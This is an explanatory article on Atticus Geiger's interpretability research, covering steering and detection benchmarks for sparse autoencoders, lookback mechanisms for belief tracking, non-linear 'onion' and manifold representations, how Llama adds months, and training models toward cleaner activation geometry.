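A separate test measured how well each method detects a concept in a text, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table shows averages over two layers in each of two models, one with 2 billion parameters and one with 9 billion.

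| Method | Steering, 0 to 2 | Detection, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trains small changes to activations) | 0.741 | – |
| LoRA (fine-tunes a few added parameters) | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction for both tasks) | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |
| Word counts | – | 0.914 |

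Prompting and LoReFT were about equal on the smaller model, but prompting was far ahead on the larger one, scoring about 1.07 to LoReFT's 0.77. ReFT-r1, the team's new method, was the only steering method to come near fine-tuning. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but among the worst for steering, which supports Geiger's decision to treat prediction and control separately. The detection scores are less impressive given that counting words, which ignores the model's activations, did almost as well as the best methods.

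Wu and colleagues blamed the poor SAE results partly on the automatic labels, which tend to describe particular words rather than more abstract concepts. When they used their labeled texts to choose better features, the detection score rose to 0.917, but the steering score stayed low, at 0.157.

Later work found that a likely reason is that a feature can seem relevant to a concept without affecting the output much. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) distinguishes features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model produce it, and the second kind steers much better.

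Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, selected features partly by their effect on the output, labeled them with the tags on Stack Exchange posts, and tuned the steering strength for each one. SAEs then came close to LoRA on AxBench but remained behind prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen consider prompting a somewhat unfair comparison, because developers had trained the model to follow instructions. Their own comparison favors SAEs, because they kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, whereas AxBench sampled its concepts without first checking that the features could steer. Their method also needed labeled data, and Geiger expected supervised methods to do better when such data is available.

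The AxBench result therefore understates how well SAEs can perform when features are selected carefully, but it still supports Geiger's demand for simple baselines. The best way to select those features remains unsettled. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) shows that taking the features with the highest statistical scores is not the best choice.

### How a model tracks beliefs

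The third study, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025), is a good example of what Geiger means by understanding. It investigates how language models keep track of what different characters believe. The project page lists five of the eight authors at Northeastern University and the others at the Technion, MIT and, in Geiger's case, the Pr(Ai)²R Group.

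In one of their stories, Bob and Carla work in a restaurant. Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character knows what the other is doing. The answer is "coffee" if the question is what Carla believes the cup contains, and "unknown" if it is what Bob believes.

The team proposed that Llama 3 70B, a larger Meta model, answers the question about Carla as follows:

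1. It records the order in which things appear. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, the bottle is the first object and the cup the second, and beer is the first drink and coffee the second.
2. At the word "coffee", it stores "second character, second object" together with "second drink". At "beer", it stores the same information with "first" throughout.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, it copies "second character, second object" to the end of the prompt, where it will produce the answer.
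4. That information matches what it stored at "coffee", so it retrieves "second drink". It has not yet retrieved the word itself.
5. It uses "second drink" to look back at "coffee" again, and this time retrieves the word.

The team calls the last two steps lookbacks. They resemble the use of a pointer in a computer program, which gives the location of some data instead of the data itself. The model processes the story before the question that determines which fact it needs. Storing each fact with a kind of address lets it find the right one later.

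One experiment tested whether an activation held "second drink" or "coffee". The team ran the model on another story in which Carla and her cup come first and the drinks are new, so that the answer to the same question is "tea". It then copied the activation from the end of that prompt into the original run. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so the activation already held the word by then. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The proposed algorithm predicts this answer, because the copied activation holds "first drink" at those layers and the first drink in the original story is beer.

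This is stronger evidence than a high score for a direction DAS learned. The swaps also worked with whole activations, so the result doesn't depend on finding a special direction.

The team then studied stories that state whether one character can see the other. If Bob can see Carla, he should know that the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues think the model marks the sentence about seeing with an identifier, then uses this identifier when processing later words to retrieve information about Carla from earlier in the text.

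To test this, they started with a story in which Bob can't see Carla and swapped in activations from one in which he can. Changing the activations at the sentence about seeing worked in layers 10 to 23, and changing them at the question and answer worked after layer 31. Between those layers, neither change worked alone, but both together did. A lookback would explain this, because it fails if only one side of the match changes. Whether the model retrieves Carla's place in the order of characters is less certain. The results fit that idea, but stories with only two characters can't confirm it.

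The mechanism also appeared in BigToM, a separate collection of stories about beliefs, so it isn't limited to the team's own templates. But the main experiments used only stories that the model answered correctly, and they don't explain why models get other questions about beliefs wrong.

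## What has he worked on since joining Goodfire?

At Goodfire, Geiger has mainly studied the shapes that concepts form in a network's activations. He and his colleagues call this neural geometry, and they have used it to steer models and to train one without showing it any correct answers.

Goodfire, based in San Francisco, is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. Its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, according to Goodfire's announcement of its $7 million seed round. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that would evaluate OpenAI's models on site.

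Geiger probably joined Goodfire around the middle of 2025, but the date is unclear. The belief-tracking study of May 2025 lists him only at Pr(Ai)²R, though affiliations on papers can lag behind a move. By that autumn he was lecturing for Goodfire, and *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) lists both affiliations.

### Teaching

Geiger's autumn lecture was one of three that Goodfire researchers gave in Surya Ganguli's interpretability course at Stanford. According to the outline in Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures*, he covered steering, causal abstraction and DAS, then used the belief-tracking study to show how to choose pairs of inputs for a swap.

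In spring 2026, he taught a full Stanford course, CS 221M, with Icard, Amir Zur and Jing Huang. According to Stanford's course page, it drew more than 200 applications, and the instructors enlarged the class but still couldn't take everyone. Five weeks of lectures, most with interactive notebooks, came before the guest speakers, who included Neel Nanda, a co-author of the argument that DAS can produce illusions. The course was new, and the instructors expect to repeat it in 2027.

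### Choosing the right pair of inputs

In his course slides, Geiger calls the design of input pairs essential for uncovering complex algorithms. *Mixing Mechanisms* illustrates this. The belief-tracking study had found that a model retrieves a fact by where it comes in the story, but its stories had only two characters. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger tested lists of up to 20 groups.

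In a short version, the original text says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. A second text says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks about Ann. The researchers copy the activation at the end of the second prompt into the run on the first. The new answer depends on what the activation holds:

- "Second group" gives "jam", the second item in the original.
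- "Ann" gives "ale", which Ann loves in the original.
- A direct pointer to the word "pie" gives "pie".

With 20 groups, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 percent of Gemma 2 2B's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms mattered more. This fits the result for lists in *Bucketing the Good Apples*. A causal model combining all three mechanisms predicted the next word's probabilities with 95 percent agreement. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same mixture in all nine models they tested.

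### Concepts that aren't directions

Many interpretability methods assume that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and that the distance along that direction gives the concept's strength. Steering vectors and SAE features are both directions, and DAS looks for a small set of them. The strong form of this assumption is that networks represent concepts only in this way.

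Geiger had helped find a counterexample before he joined Goodfire. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Potts, Manning and Geiger trained networks that read one symbol at a time to memorise and repeat sequences of up to nine random symbols. They expected each position in the sequence to have its own directions, and used a version of DAS to look for them. It found them in the largest networks but not in the smallest, although the smallest still repeated at least 95 percent of the sequences correctly.

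The small networks turned out to store every symbol in the same space but at a different scale for each position. The number 314 works in a roughly similar way, since it holds three digits on one line and separates them by size. To change the symbol at position j from A to B, the team edited the activation h as follows:

h′ = h + s_j (e_B − e_A).

Here e_A and e_B are learned vectors for the two symbols, and s_j is the scale for that position. The team called these onion representations because each position is like a layer and any direction cuts through several layers.

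The table shows how often each kind of edit produced the intended sequence, in percent.

| Size of activation | Directions for each symbol | Directions for each pair of neighbouring symbols | A scale for each position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0 | 1 | 87 |
| 128 | 1 | 54 | 89 |
| 256 | 18 | 97 | 91 |
| 1,024 | 100 | 100 | 94 |

This refutes the strong assumption, but only in toy networks with very little room. The networks used ordinary directions once they had enough space.

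### The mountain car

Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* (May 2026), with Geiger as first author, makes the much broader claim that curved shapes are abundant in real models because training data carries traces of the world's structure. For example, December is close to January and the two appear in similar contexts, so language models place the months on a loop.

The essay's main example comes from mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car must get out of a valley. The team ignored that goal and trained a model to predict the next image from the car's current state and a random push to the left or right. They then recorded the model's activations for images of the car at different places, and found that these formed a curve on which neighbouring car positions were next to each other.

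To test whether the model used this string, they fitted a smooth curve, called a manifold, to it and moved an activation along the curve. The car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill.

Ordinary steering would instead take the straight line between the activations for two positions:

h(t) = (1 − t) h_A + t h_B, with t going from 0 to 1.

Both ends of this line are on the string, but most of the points between them are not. The later parts of the model learned to draw the car from activations on or near the string, so an activation far from it doesn't correspond to any position and the picture becomes garbled. On a circle, for example, the midpoint between the opposite points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) is (0, 0), which is equally far from every point on the circle. In the car model, some straight lines also crossed a distant part of the string, and the car suddenly jumped to the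 position represented there.

Allowing curves brings back the worry that a flexible enough map can make almost any explanation fit a network. This is less of a concern for the mountain-car test, because the team didn't train the curve to produce the images they wanted. They fitted it to existing activations and then checked its effect on the output.

Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* (May 2026) reports a similar contrast in Llama 3.1 8B, whose activations for the days of the week form a circle. When the team moved an activation around the circle from Monday to Friday, the likely answer changed to Tuesday, Wednesday, Thursday and then Friday. When they moved it in a straight line instead, the model sometimes predicted words that weren't days. The team then searched for activations that would produce the smooth sequence of answers, without using the circle. The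 path they found had nearly the same shape as the circle.

The post compares curved steering only with straight-line steering. In 2024 Geiger wanted researchers to compare steering with prompting too, so the weekday result doesn't yet answer his question about when steering is worth using.

### A milder view of sparse autoencoders

Geiger's main objection to SAEs in 2024 was that they learn without experiments. In *The World Inside Neural Networks*, he and his co-authors add that SAEs tend to "shatter" a manifold into pieces that look unrelated. Their example is a curve the team found in a language model, which arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" at one end through "car" to "wire" at the other. The essay lists 23 SAE features that together rebuild this curve. Their labels include "Words beginning with 'Hor'", statistical correlation terms and the names of parties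 in legal opinions, but none is about rhyme.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, which Geiger co-authored two weeks later, is more precise about this. The team trained SAEs on artificial data containing known shapes, such as spheres and doughnuts, and varied how many features the SAE could use for each activation. Sometimes each point on a shape got its own feature, which is shattering in the strict sense, and sometimes a few shared features worked as coordinates for the whole shape. In real models, the team found something in between, which it calls dilution, where each feature covers a region and the regions overlap. For example, on a temperature curve, one feature responds to cold weather at one end and another to extreme heat at the other.

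Dilution means researchers can recover a curve by recombining the right features. The team grouped features by statistical patterns in when they were active, then examined the space each group covered. This revealed several curves in Llama 3.1 8B without requiring labeled examples.

Both essays call SAEs useful despite their limitations, a warmer view than Geiger's 2024 prediction that they would never supply the features for critical systems. Several people wrote each essay, though, so the change in tone may not be all his. The substance has changed less than the tone, since the grouping method uses SAEs for discovery, which he had already allowed for. His old objection also still applies to the method, because the groups come from observed activations alone. The second essay describes finding the shapes as "only half the battle", since researchers also need to know how the model computes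 with them.

### How Llama adds months

Geiger was one of three senior authors on *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026), which found that Llama 3.1 8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, adding 6 to get 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does this even though it places the months on a circle and could instead move six steps around it.

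They first used DAS to trace the addition to the last word of the prompt in layer 18. Just before that layer's main block of neurons, swapping either the starting month or the number of months to add gave the predicted answer over 95 percent of the time. Just after it, swapping the starting month worked about 80 percentage points less often, and the activation held the result instead. But the circle of months didn't reliably appear at that word until layers 22 to 25, too late to have done the addition.

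Next they swapped activations between tasks. Pasting the result of "6 + 8 =" into a month question made the model answer "February", and such swaps worked about as often as the model normally gets month questions right. In the other direction, pasting the result of "six months after August" into an addition problem made the model answer 14 and never a month. The sums 3 and 15 both correspond to March, but after a swap they came out as different numbers, so the model had not yet wrapped 15 around to 3. These swaps gave the predicted number in over 60 percent of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high.

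The same test helped explain the model's mistakes. For month questions that Llama got wrong, such as "twenty months after October", the swap still produced the correct sum 63 percent of the time. Often the model had added correctly and then failed to turn the sum into a month.

Llama does use circles for the addition, but they are circles for numbers. A circle with period T places the number n at

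(cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)),

like a clock with T hours. The model uses periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit base-10 arithmetic, and has no special circle of period 12 for this step. The number 14 is at 4 on the period-10 clock and at 0 on the period-2 clock, which separates even numbers from odd ones. When the team switched off the two neurons for the period-2 clock, the model gave more probability to the numbers on either side of the right answer.

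About 0.2 percent of the neurons in the layer's main block, 28 in all, perform most of this computation. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 percent, while switching off all the others in the block reduced it only to 86 percent. This finding is much better supported than the suspect "carry" feature that *Parasite Features* describes in the same model, because deleting that feature's dimensions had little effect.

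Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions about adding forwards, and they don't explain how the model converts the sum back to a month. Their result is also a warning for the study of neural geometry, because the circle of months is easy to see but isn't what the model uses to add.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Geiger's colleague Nick Cammarata argues for studying single neurons and their connections directly, without first training an SAE. Potts considers the essay little more than a hunch, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026).

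### Training the shape instead of the answer

In November 2026, Todd and colleagues, with Geiger as the last author, trained Llama 3.1 8B to form cleaner shapes in its activations, without ever training it on the right answers. Fine-tuning normally shows a model the right answers and lets its activations change in whatever way helps.

They started with 1,074 month questions that added up to 95 months. Llama was always right when the sum was 12 or less, but its overall accuracy was 36.3 percent. The team added a small set of trainable parameters and used only questions with sums up to 24 for training. At layer 18, they calculated the average activation for each starting month and each number of months to add, and pulled these averages towards evenly spaced points on the number circles. On the period-5 circle, for example, 3 and 8 have the same target. The quantity to minimise was

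L = L_mean + λ L_spread.

L_mean measures how far the averages are from their targets. L_spread controls how widely activations for the same value scatter, and λ sets its weight.

The second task was to continue text with lines of a fixed width, breaking each line in the right place. This requires a model to track how many characters it has written since the last break. Llama represents that count roughly as a helix. The team trained the model towards a perfect helix on lines of up to 150 characters, then tested it on lines of up to 300.

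| | Month questions, percent correct | Line breaks, average error in characters |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 36.3 | 13.5 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 71.9 | 4.6 |
| Training only the shape | 73.3 | 7.3 |
| Original model with the sharpened shape swapped in | 37.3 | 12.9 |

The two kinds of training did about equally well on months. Ordinary fine-tuning was better overall on line breaks, mainly when the model had seen only a few earlier lines. With five or more earlier lines, the difference was about 0.4 characters.

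The last row is the most surprising. When the team copied the sharpened circles or helix from a trained model into the original one, the original model's performance barely changed. On months, copying a random set of directions did no better or worse. But copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the gain, so training towards the shape must also have changed something outside it. The line-break task also supports this, since ordinary fine-tuning gave better results but made the helix only slightly cleaner.

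The earlier month study suggests a possible reason. If Llama often has the right sum and fails only when converting it to a month, cleaner circles for the input numbers wouldn't fix the mistake. Todd and colleagues see their results as support for the earlier explanations of both tasks. The results show that those explanations can guide training, but not that blurred shapes caused the errors.

The team expects the method to be most useful where correct answers are scarce or hard to specify, as in models trained on biological data. The team has not yet tested it there, and someone would first have to discover which shape the model should have.
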